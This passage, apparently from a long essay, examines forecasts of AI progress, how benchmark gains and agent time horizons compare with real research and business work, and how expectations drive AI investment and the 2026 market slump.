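Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was also more accurate about technology than about society. It correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then into agents. It also predicted that large training runs would pay for themselves by 2023. But Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that most of the scenario's political, geopolitical and cultural predictions failed. Forecasters could get much of the technology right by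 extending the trends in computing and test scores, but few comparable trends exist for elections, laws or public opinion.

### Why a few misses don't prove a lasting bias

The strongest evidence that forecasters are biased towards caution is that they repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores. But these errors are not independent. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, so a forecaster who fails to anticipate a single better model can underestimate all three scores.

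The probabilities from the 2022 tournament show how much this matters. If the four outcomes in the table had nothing to do with one another, the experts' chance of seeing all of them would be

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 = 0.002,

or about one in 500. For the superforecasters, it would be about one in 32,000. Such results would be very hard to put down to bad luck. At the other extreme, suppose that a single cause decided all four outcomes, so that the least likely one never happened without the others. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the Olympiad result alone, 8.6% for experts and 2.3% for superforecasters. The experts' record would be only mildly surprising. The truth lies somewhere between these extremes, and the superforecasters look too cautious in either case.

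More benchmarks help surprisingly little when their errors are related. If any two of n errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent errors. With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, the result is 1.4. A forecaster who underestimates all ten has therefore provided little more evidence of bias than one who underestimates a single benchmark.

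The choice of benchmarks can also skew the results. Forecasting contests tend to use tests that current models do badly on, because tests they have mastered leave little to predict. When the best MATH score was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 12.7 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. This makes large underestimates more likely, and people remember those, but it does not excuse a 90% range that was far too narrow.

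If forecasters have a lasting bias, it should recur across different people, questions and years. Benchmark forecasts for 2022 were too low, as were the 2022 tournament's forecasts for 2024 and 2025. But Steinhardt and Metaculus did well for 2023, and the survey's forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests. Since then, the expert panel's forecasts have been too low on programming problems and probably on time horizons. This suggests that forecasters tend to expect too little progress but can partly correct for this, so that adding the same correction to every forecast would not work.

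Using that tendency to adjust the dates for general AI would be even riskier. The early researchers who gave such dates mostly erred in the opposite direction, and a test score can rise quickly while other requirements for general AI remain unmet. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who made better short-term forecasts in the tournament didn't hold consistently different views about long-term risks. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Using such a rule doesn't require judging whether people are too excited or too cautious, but it will fail whenever the trend breaks.

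## Whether faster benchmark progress shows in real work

Benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected, but for most people a speed-up matters only if it changes how much work they can do. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why scores can rise without a matching change in work. They distinguish advances in AI from the products built with them, and both from the adoption of those products across the economy. A new model can raise a benchmark score immediately, but developers may then need years to turn it into a reliable product. Organisations change their procedures more slowly still, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

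Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that benchmarks measure the capabilities that matter at work. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can practise law, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. If they are right, the measured speed-up of 2024 could be real and still be a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Any effect on work should appear early inside AI companies, where staff get new models first and much of the work is programming. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that charts of time horizons are badly misleading even at these companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

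For comparison, he also estimated time horizons from benchmark scores. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% time horizon doubles with roughly every five-point gain on the ECI. At that rate, the horizons would be about six and nine hours, which are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, respectively. Both values are extrapolations, because the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart was only about four hours by Naam's reading, and slightly over three when METR first added the model. Still, four hours is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, and three hours is 11 times as long. Naam estimated that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

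Naam's figure for OpenAI includes a correction in the company's favour, because the model does not cause every failure. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools can fail. If one task in ten is impossible, for example, an agent that completes 72% of all tasks completes 80% of the possible ones. Naam is unsure how large the correction should be but thinks it hardly affects his conclusions.

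OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), uses data from ordinary work rather than a test. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked of them. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out those with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

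OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam cites OpenAI's data as evidence that progress is slow, although these gains look rapid.

METR's formula for time horizons helps to explain how both can be true. Suppose each success rate applies to a task in the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. The formula then gives these horizons:

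| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as recent estimates of its growth on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length. On a flatter curve, success reaches 80% only on tasks much shorter than those at the 50% horizon.

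The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because this calculation includes no correction for bad tasks. The 80% values also lie far outside the two ranges, so they are sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, with a doubling time of under eight months. Naam's claim that the gap with benchmarks is widening rests mainly on the change between June and October, and four months of such data are weak evidence, though the large gap itself is harder to dismiss.

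OpenAI acknowledges that a change in the mix of tasks could also distort the trend. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers gave them equal numbers of both, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring then grew to 70% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 63% even if the agents hadn't improved. The trend can also hide real improvement when researchers give a better model harder work.

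### Why benchmark hours and working hours differ

Part of Naam's gap comes from differences in whose working speed is used to measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, but an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google base their estimates on the speed of their own specialists, a task they count as one hour could count as up to ten hours on METR's scale. The same difference might also help explain why AI helped experienced developers so little on their own projects in METR's first trial.

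Naam accepts this point but replies that it can't account for a gap of 33 or 41 times. Even after the full tenfold allowance, a factor of three to four remains. This is a much smaller discrepancy, equal to seven or eight months of progress at a doubling time of four months. But ten is the upper end of the estimate, so the remaining gap could be larger. METR also bases its task lengths on successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which would widen Naam's gap further.

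The rest probably has to do with the tasks themselves. A benchmark task needs a clear goal and a result that a computer can check, while a researcher's request may be vague and depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. METR has been trying to make its tests more like real work. In its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The update, which was not a reply to Naam, added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

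In METR's update, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that required judgement. The models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

Models can be unreliable even at simpler work. ShellBench, which is based on more than ten million anonymised interactions with AI agents, tests agents on personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and outdated information. The leading agents failed more than a third of attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, but when given the same task three times, it succeeded every time in less than half of cases. In one task,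 agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in about 80% of attempts.

Such results support the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's complaint, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that METR's best-known chart covers only software tasks and requires only 50% success. He points out that a model with a 16-hour horizon on that chart may be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

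The 80% standard is also arbitrary, because the value of an unreliable agent depends on how easily people can check its work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and an agent completes it 46% of the time. If the researcher needs 15 minutes to check the result and does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the task takes 15 + 0.54 × 180 minutes on average, or about 112 minutes instead of 180. If the check takes 90 minutes, the average rises to about 187 minutes, and the researcher would be faster working alone. An agent can therefore save a lot of time on tasks many times longer than its 80% horizon if its mistakes are easy to find.

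Faster benchmark progress often doesn't show in real work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. The agents succeeded more often at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%).

### From completed tasks to faster research

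OpenAI's researchers value their agents. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Their behavior has changed too. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had run into trouble, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

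The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the work agents do each day rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. Infobae dates this increase from May to October. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September.

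The company's models have improved much more slowly than that. On OpenAI's version of the ECI, progress since August 2025 has run at 16.4 points a year, 17% faster than the 14 that Epoch found for the industry since late 2024. Much of the period since August 2025 came before the surge in agent use, so the 16.4 figure may not yet reflect what the agents have contributed. Still, a workday of agent time is clearly worth less than a researcher's workday.

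One reason may be that people still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But some people who worked on the first stage of training the newer GPT-6.2 Astra said they developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

Google's safety report on its latest large model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the research are becoming automated. Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reports that before the Gemini 4 launch, some employees complained that the model did better on benchmarks than in their own work, particularly in coding. Google disputed this, and another employee denied that the model struggled with messy, real tasks.

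The strongest evidence on the other side is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz considers that several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, while Naam finds the same scenario wrong by a factor of more than 100. Mowshowitz judges the scenario by how fast a company improves its models, and Naam by how long a task an agent can reliably finish alone. A company could double its pace with agents that reliably finish only short tasks, if its researchers run many at once and catch their mistakes. Naam also attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up, and criticises the company for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI does.

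### More code, but not many more products

Outside the AI companies, the best figures come from programming, because developers leave a record of nearly everything they do. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that 802 developers roughly doubled the number of code changes they merged (added to a shared program). This count doesn't depend on how much faster developers feel they work, but those who use AI may make more changes of less value.

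Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

Such a loss can occur when only part of the work speeds up. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much code. If writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole release becomes only 1.3 times faster. The remaining 64% might be deciding what to build, reviewing code, testing it and talking to customers. Downloads are also limited by the time people have for new apps, which doesn't grow just because developers can produce more of them.

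Narayanan argued in a September note on Anthropic's measurements of its own research that it takes several separate steps to get from delegating tasks to automating them, then to automating a whole process, and then to faster progress. He recalls that a year earlier, many people expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since roughly reached that point and release software somewhat faster, but the benefit to users is unclear, and developers have to deal with poorer code and burnout. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern, though he admits that one precedent doesn't guarantee this.

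His explanation is that companies can give AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task. People are left with the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. So even if AI did every task, the remaining human work would be a bottleneck.

### Adoption and earnings

The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. It has changed the wording of its question, so a chart that joins the older and newer answers can show a jump caused by the new wording. When the wording stayed the same, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is a pace of six percentage points a year, far more gradual than the growth in time horizons. But the share is a crude measure, because it can't exceed 100% and it rises only when a firm starts using AI, not when existing users begin to rely on it much more.

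The consulting firm McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40% of surveyed companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that saw any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. The size of the effect could still have grown, because a firm whose gains rose from 1% of earnings to 10% would have answered yes both times.

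### Normal technology or a delay

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, accepts that people in the AI industry were right about how fast the models would improve. He finds the lack of economic growth, job losses and changes to daily life more puzzling as a result. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* also contrasts fast-improving models with their weak effect on output. In a follow-up, Hanania says he considers AI a normal technology and prefers market indicators to the opinions of industry insiders. When a critic cited the trends in time horizons and the ECI against him, he replied that Naam's work suggests such charts can mislead.

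Others expect AI's effects on work to arrive late, as electricity's did. At first, factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the old layout, in which one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. This took until the 1920s, about forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, so factory output in 1890 was a poor guide to how much electricity would matter.

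But Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity as well, because slow adoption is part of what they mean by a normal technology. Under both readings, we would expect small economic effects a few years after ChatGPT, so Hanania's observation barely helps us choose between them, though it does count against anyone who expected upheaval by now. The readings differ on what happens next. The effects will build up over decades if people have to reorganise each industry themselves, but they could come much faster than they did with electricity if AI also learns to do the work between the tasks, because people would no longer be the bottleneck.

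OpenAI could provide an early test by publishing its success rates for another year, for the same kinds of tasks, measured the same way. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 minutes to more than two hours by October 2027. If it doubled every 19 months, as the two success rates imply, it would reach only about 25 minutes by then.

Benchmark progress can be tested outside the AI companies on work that customers have already paid for. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including documents, audio, video and 3D models. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's result in place of the freelancer's. If the ECI keeps climbing by about 15 points a year while the acceptance rate hardly changes, benchmark progress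 is not carrying over to ordinary work. A rising rate would be weaker evidence that it is carrying over, because the index leaves out projects that require direct contact with clients, which may be exactly the sort of work that people continue to do.

In software, releases and downloads should begin to catch up with coding activity if the current gap is only a delay. For businesses, the most useful figures would come from following the same firms over several years. If companies need time to reorganise, earnings should improve first at those that adopted agents first, and the gains should grow each year. If early adopters still benefit no more than newcomers after three or four years, a delay will be a much less plausible explanation.

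## How the impression of a jump feeds hype and investment

Investors are putting money into AI before there is proof that it improves ordinary work. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the four largest buyers of AI computing equipment, plan to invest over $700 billion in 2026, partly because of what they expect AI to do in later years. Even when such expectations turn out to be wrong, they determine where money and people go in the meantime.

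### From a striking result to a promise

The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente saw a technological promise as a kind of unwritten contract. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, quote his view that promises can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". Later sociologists have described how this works, roughly in four steps.

Hype begins when a laboratory announces a striking result, such as a model passing a difficult exam, and the laboratory, a journalist or an investor presents it as a sign of much more to come. Brown and Michael point out that calling a discovery a "breakthrough" presents it as a single moment and leaves out the long, uncertain work behind it. A series of small improvements can therefore look like a jump to the public.

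The promise then attracts money and people. It matters most before a technology has a useful product, because there are no sales yet to persuade anyone. In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argue that expectations help produce the future they describe by guiding research and encouraging investment.

Once enough people believe the promise, rivals have to respond, even if they doubt it, because missing a real revolution seems worse than wasting some money. Japan's Fifth Generation project had this effect on American and British officials in the 1980s. In 2026, the four largest buyers all raised their spending plans after January. SpaceX, which also builds AI data centres, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*,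 which draws on the Financial Times.

Finally, funders hold the field to what it promised. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that AI shares fell sharply after the chip company Broadcom confirmed its long-term target for AI revenue in June 2026 but did not raise it. Investors had evidently come to expect a bigger promise each time. Moravec remembered the same pressure from the 1970s, when his colleagues felt they could not offer DARPA less than they had in their last proposal.

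An impression of rapid progress can also lead investors to sell some AI-related shares. When Anthropic added legal, sales and marketing tools to its Claude Cowork product, investors sold shares in software companies that might lose customers to it. They sold shares in memory-chip makers after Google Research released TurboQuant, a way to run models with far less memory, and again in July when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a cheaper model. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst at Purpose Investments, told Investing News Network in March that the market was "so extremely narrative driven".

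The sociologists' evidence comes mostly from case studies, many of them in biotechnology. Brown and Michael interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans (xenotransplantation), a field that had disappointed many of its supporters. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, holds that early hype is often far out of proportion to the eventual outcome. In a separate article, Brown describes biotechnology as swinging between hype and disappointment, but concedes that this picture might be exaggerated. Case studies like these can show how a promise attracts money, but not how often promises fail, because researchers tend to choose fields with dramatic histories.

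### The hype cycle and Amara's law

The best-known description of hype comes from business. In 1995 Jackie Fenn, an analyst who had joined the research firm Gartner the year before, drew a curve of how expectations of a new technology rise and fall. It became an annual Gartner report, and its five phases are now common terms in marketing:

- Technology trigger: A possible breakthrough attracts attention, often before anyone can buy a usable product.
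- Peak of inflated expectations: Early successes get publicity, although many other attempts fail.
- Trough of disillusionment: Trials disappoint, interest fades and some suppliers go out of business.
- Slope of enlightenment: Companies learn where the technology is useful, and better versions appear.
- Plateau of productivity: The technology spreads widely.

Few technologies follow the curve, though it seems to offer a compromise between believers and sceptics by showing both to be right in the end. In 2016 Michael Mullany compared Gartner's charts since 2000 with what had happened, and found that few technologies passed through a recognisable cycle and that Gartner had failed to spot most of the important ones early. In 2024 The Economist similarly estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of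 those that fell into the trough never recovered.

If both of The Economist's figures describe the same technologies, a fifth of all technologies crash and then recover, and they make up four tenths of those that crash. Out of 100 technologies, roughly 20 would crash and recover, 30 would crash for good and 50 would never crash. So someone who thinks AI is at a peak can't conclude that a trough must follow, and an investor who has just lost money can't count on a recovery.

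Even when a technology follows Gartner's hype cycle, it may do so for reasons other than the ones Gartner gives. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argued in October 2026 that social dynamics alone can make expectations rise, fall and recover, whether or not the technology matures. If they are right, a recovery in enthusiasm for AI would be poor evidence that the systems had become more useful.

Amara's law, named after the American researcher Roy Amara, similarly holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Exponential growth bias could produce both errors. Suppose a technology's total effect after t years is 2^t − 1, while the public expects it to grow by ten units a year. After three years the public expects 30 and gets 7, but after eight years it expects 80 and gets 255. The actual effect overtakes the expected one just before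 the end of the sixth year.

If the public had expected 100 units a year, expectations and reality would have crossed after almost ten years. This makes the law hard to test. Amara did not say how long the short run lasts, so a supporter can answer any disappointment by asking for more time. The examples also tend to be technologies that succeeded, such as computers and the internet, because people don't wait to see whether they underestimated the long-run effect of a failed one. Brooks's view that people overrate AI now and underrate its distant future fits Amara's law, but many other histories of AI would fit it too.

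### When products and measurements disagree

Most people judge the pace of AI by the products they use and the headlines they read. Three recent episodes show how much the impression they get can differ from measured progress.

In November 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. The Information and Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic, and many articles about AI hitting a wall followed. Lovely (2025) replied in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that progress had continued where ordinary users could not see it. In June 2023, the best model barely beat chance on a set of very hard science questions. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored above human experts, and in December the company announced o3, which did better still. On a test of repairing real software, the best score rose from 4.4%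 to about 72% in a year.

In a follow-up, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), Lovely recalls that most big news sites ignored o3, and that the next day's headlines in the New York Times and elsewhere still suggested a slowdown. That summer, he had himself predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint.

The reports of a wall may have been true, since Sutskever was talking about one method and reasoning models improved by another. But the headlines described trouble with the first method as a slowdown of the whole field, about half a year after progress on Epoch's index sped up, according to Epoch. Lovely's case had weaknesses too. The software problems came from public projects, so models may have seen some of the solutions in training. He also cited a paper claiming large gains from AI in materials science, and had to correct both articles after MIT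 concluded that the paper should be withdrawn.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. Some missed the warmer manner of the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon restored for paying customers. A fault in the system that chose which model answered also made GPT-5 seem worse on its first day. Yet on METR's revised tasks, GPT-5 was about five months ahead of the exponential trend from GPT-4.

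GPT-5 disappointed people partly because of which earlier model they compared it with. Its name made GPT-4 the obvious comparison, and GPT-4's time horizon was about five minutes on the tasks METR then used. GPT-5's was 138 minutes, nearly five doublings longer. But OpenAI had released o3 only four months earlier, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5's was just over half a doubling longer than that. People who already used the best models saw a small improvement, and those who cared mostly about the chatbot's tone thought it had got worse.

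In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, which set off alarmed posts on social media. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart because it could do nearly all of METR's tasks. Marcus was responding to this alarm when he complained about the 50% bar and the software-only tasks. He pointed out that the existing tasks could still measure plenty of progress at 80% or 95% success. He also attributed much of the recent gain to added tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, rather than to larger models.

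His objection to the 50% bar affects the level of the chart more than its slope. Mythos's 80% horizon, just over three hours, was slightly below GPT-5's 50% horizon from the previous August, so the stricter standard set progress back by about eight months. If the curve of success against task length keeps its shape, a higher bar always means a fixed delay. METR's formula puts it at

doublings lost = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β,

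where p is the required success rate and β the steepness of the curve. Mythos's two horizons imply a β of at most about 0.58. At that value a 95% standard costs five doublings, or some 20 months at four months each, and a 99% standard costs eight. Nobody has good data at those levels, as Marcus stresses. In OpenAI's records of real work, moreover, the curve did not keep its shape, and the 80% horizon hardly moved while the 50% horizon grew quickly.

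The software-only objection is stronger, because a programming test doesn't measure other kinds of work, whatever success rate is used. Marcus gave both sides something to check by guessing that Mythos would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, Scale AI's collection of freelance projects.

Visible products and measured ability can therefore change at different times. In late 2024, ability rose while the familiar chatbots seemed unchanged. ChatGPT transformed the product in 2022, but the abilities behind it had mostly developed earlier. Markets also respond to products. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, AI and chip shares fell worldwide. Chip shares recovered within about a week as Meta's new assistant, Muse, became a hit, according to Investing News Network.

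### What studies of the press have found

In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published an early long-term study of AI in the press. They had online workers rate passages that mentioned AI in the New York Times from 1986 to 2016. Discussion of AI rose sharply from 2009. It was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, although worries about jobs, ethics and loss of control grew towards the end.

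The rise began three years before deep learning won the ImageNet contest, so the win can't have started it. But the study covers only one newspaper and ends well before ChatGPT.

*Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026) describes a November 2026 study of warnings about financial bubbles. Researchers from Cambridge University and the London Business School used language models to analyse 795,964 articles from 170 years of The Economist. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months. Such collapses followed about 5.7% of the time, so the warnings overstated the danger by a factor of three and a half.

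After unusually intense warnings, returns still tended to be lower over the next one to two years, especially on the Nasdaq, an American stock exchange with many technology companies. The long slump after the dot-com boom peaked in 2000 probably strongly influences the Nasdaq results. The researchers' index put the probability of a bubble in September 2026 at up to 97%, higher than at the 2000 peak, but this is not a forecast of a crash.

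The two studies don't contradict each other. Journalists can be hopeful about what AI will do and still think its shares cost too much.

### Spending that can make the promise come true

Unlike most false promises, a promise about AI can partly come true because people believe it. Belief attracts money, which buys the computing power to make better models, and those models then seem to justify the belief. The four largest buyers invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times. Their latest plans for 2026 total between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The table compares these plans with the amounts for January to September from a Turkish news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026).

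| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent by September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $176 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $132 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $106 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $83 billion |

These sums cover all long-term investment, including Amazon's warehouses, but most of the recent growth has gone into chips and data centres. The Wall Street Journal put AI investment at 3.6% of American economic output in September, compared with 2.2% for nineteenth-century railways and 1.1% for the internet build-out of 1996 to 2003.

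If every doubling of computing brings the same gain in ability, a rough calculation suggests that flat spending would remove well over half of the progress that comes from buying more computing. When spending grows by a factor of s a year and a dollar buys c times as much computing each year, the computing that companies buy doubles log₂ s + log₂ c times a year. Planned spending for 2026 is about 1.8 times that of 2025, which gives 0.85 doublings. Chips that double in performance per dollar every 20 months, as they did in the old trend, add 0.6. The total is 1.45 doublings a year, and it would fall to 0.6 if spending stayed flat.

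The calculation leaves out new methods and treats all computing alike, although companies use much of it to serve customers. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's latest acceleration, though money may have helped in other ways.

In the 1980s, spending more money did much less to fulfill the promise, because expert systems remained brittle even when companies paid for more rules. Today's methods do improve with more spending. Since the size of a training run predicts a model's training loss well, companies can partly predict what their money will buy, but they don't know whether customers will pay enough for it.

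The same loop can run backwards. If investors lose confidence, companies will buy less computing, models will improve more slowly, and the slowdown will seem to prove the investors right. A slowdown after a market crash could therefore mean that AI had reached a technical limit, or only that funding had fallen.

### The bubble dispute

In a bubble, prices rise far above what future profits can justify. By early December 2026, many investors feared that one had begun to burst. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 47.5% of its market value and the Nasdaq Composite index fell 17.9%. Some of the loss was later recovered, but Nvidia fell another 7% on 4 December. *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes that fall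 to doubts about whether AI companies can earn enough to pay for their infrastructure.

Anthropic went public in the middle of the slump, raising a record $93.5 billion at $83 a share. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, 19 November, but lost more than 60% of that gain the next day.

People who see a bubble point to the buyers' finances. The four companies' investments used up 64% of the cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2025, and almost all of it in the same period a year later. In the third quarter, the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon (the money left after running costs and investment) fell to minus $45.2 billion, from $36.4 billion a year earlier. The companies therefore need to borrow or sell shares, just as higher interest rates have made borrowing more expensive.

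The circular deals are another worry. WXXI News' *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) explains that Nvidia owns shares in AI companies such as Anthropic and lends them money, and that these companies buy its chips. So part of Nvidia's sales depends on its own money. If these customers ran into trouble, Nvidia could lose sales, loans and the value of its shares at the same time.

On the other side, Hank Smith of the investment firm Haverford Trust argues that large, established companies are driving this boom, whereas many dot-com firms had no profits or even revenue. Customers are also using the new capacity. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business rose 39% in a year, to $46 billion in the third quarter, and Nvidia reported strong results in the same week its shares plunged. In *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the consultancy Capital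 Economics expected the falls to continue, while Goldman Sachs kept its optimistic forecast.

Whether Anthropic's share price is justified depends heavily on how fast its sales grow. Business Today's *Anthropic shares plunge after record IPO* puts the company's value at about 40 times its sales over the past year. Suppose it eventually keeps a quarter of its sales as profit and investors pay 20 times profit, close to the current average for large American companies. It would then be worth five times its sales. Sales would have to grow eightfold just to support the same value, and to 8 × 1.1^n times their present level after n years for investors to earn 10% a year. That would take three and a half years if sales double every year, almost seven at 50% annual growth, and more than twelve at 30%.

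A buyer who expects years of doubling may find the shares cheap, while one who expects 30% growth should find them far too expensive. If the first buyer is wrong, the mistake is what Marcus calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy", which is expecting a baby that doubles its weight in a few months to keep doubling it until college. He applied the term to a forecast that Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030.

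The fall in prices doesn't clearly reflect investors' opinion of AI either. WXXI News also lists the September rise in interest rates, the Democrats' midterm victory after promises of tougher regulation, and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. In The National's *Anthropic's post-IPO slide shows hype not enough to ease AI investor fears* (2026), Mathieu Racheter of the bank Julius Baer explains that expensive financing limits what investors will pay even when earnings are strong. The effect can be large. A business that pays out $1 next year, and 5% more every year after that, is worth $33 to investors who require an 8% return but only $25 to those who require 9%. The one-point increase in the required return cuts the value of the business by a quarter, even though its prospects haven't changed.

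It is unclear whether share prices will fall further. In CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026), Chris Larkin of Morgan Stanley notes that since 1983 only five of 15 similar falls from a record high have turned into losses of 20% or more. By 1 December the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had not fallen that far, though shares in the software company Oracle had lost 70% since their peak the year before. Even a crash would not show that the technology had failed. The dot-com crash ruined many investors in companies that had correctly predicted how important the internet would become.

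### Who gains from claims of speed

A company about to sell shares benefits if buyers believe its technology is improving quickly. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published its finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace. OpenAI may follow with a share sale in 2027. Chip makers and investors who already own AI shares gain from the same belief. Sceptics have interests too, since some investors bet on falling prices, and both alarm and ridicule attract readers.

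If a company has an interest in announcing rapid progress and would do so whether or not it was happening, the announcement isn't evidence for or against that progress. It makes sense to look for evidence the company doesn't control. METR is funded by donations and reached its own conclusions, so its estimate is stronger evidence than a statement from Anthropic, even though Anthropic supplied the data and decided which parts the public could see.

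A company may also have conflicting interests, wanting to impress investors with its speed while reassuring regulators that nothing dangerous is happening. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had, overall, understated the acceleration. Anyone who automatically discounted the company's claims of speed would have moved further from METR's estimate. As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish audited accounts, so outsiders will be able to check its revenue and spending, but not how fast its unreleased models are improving.
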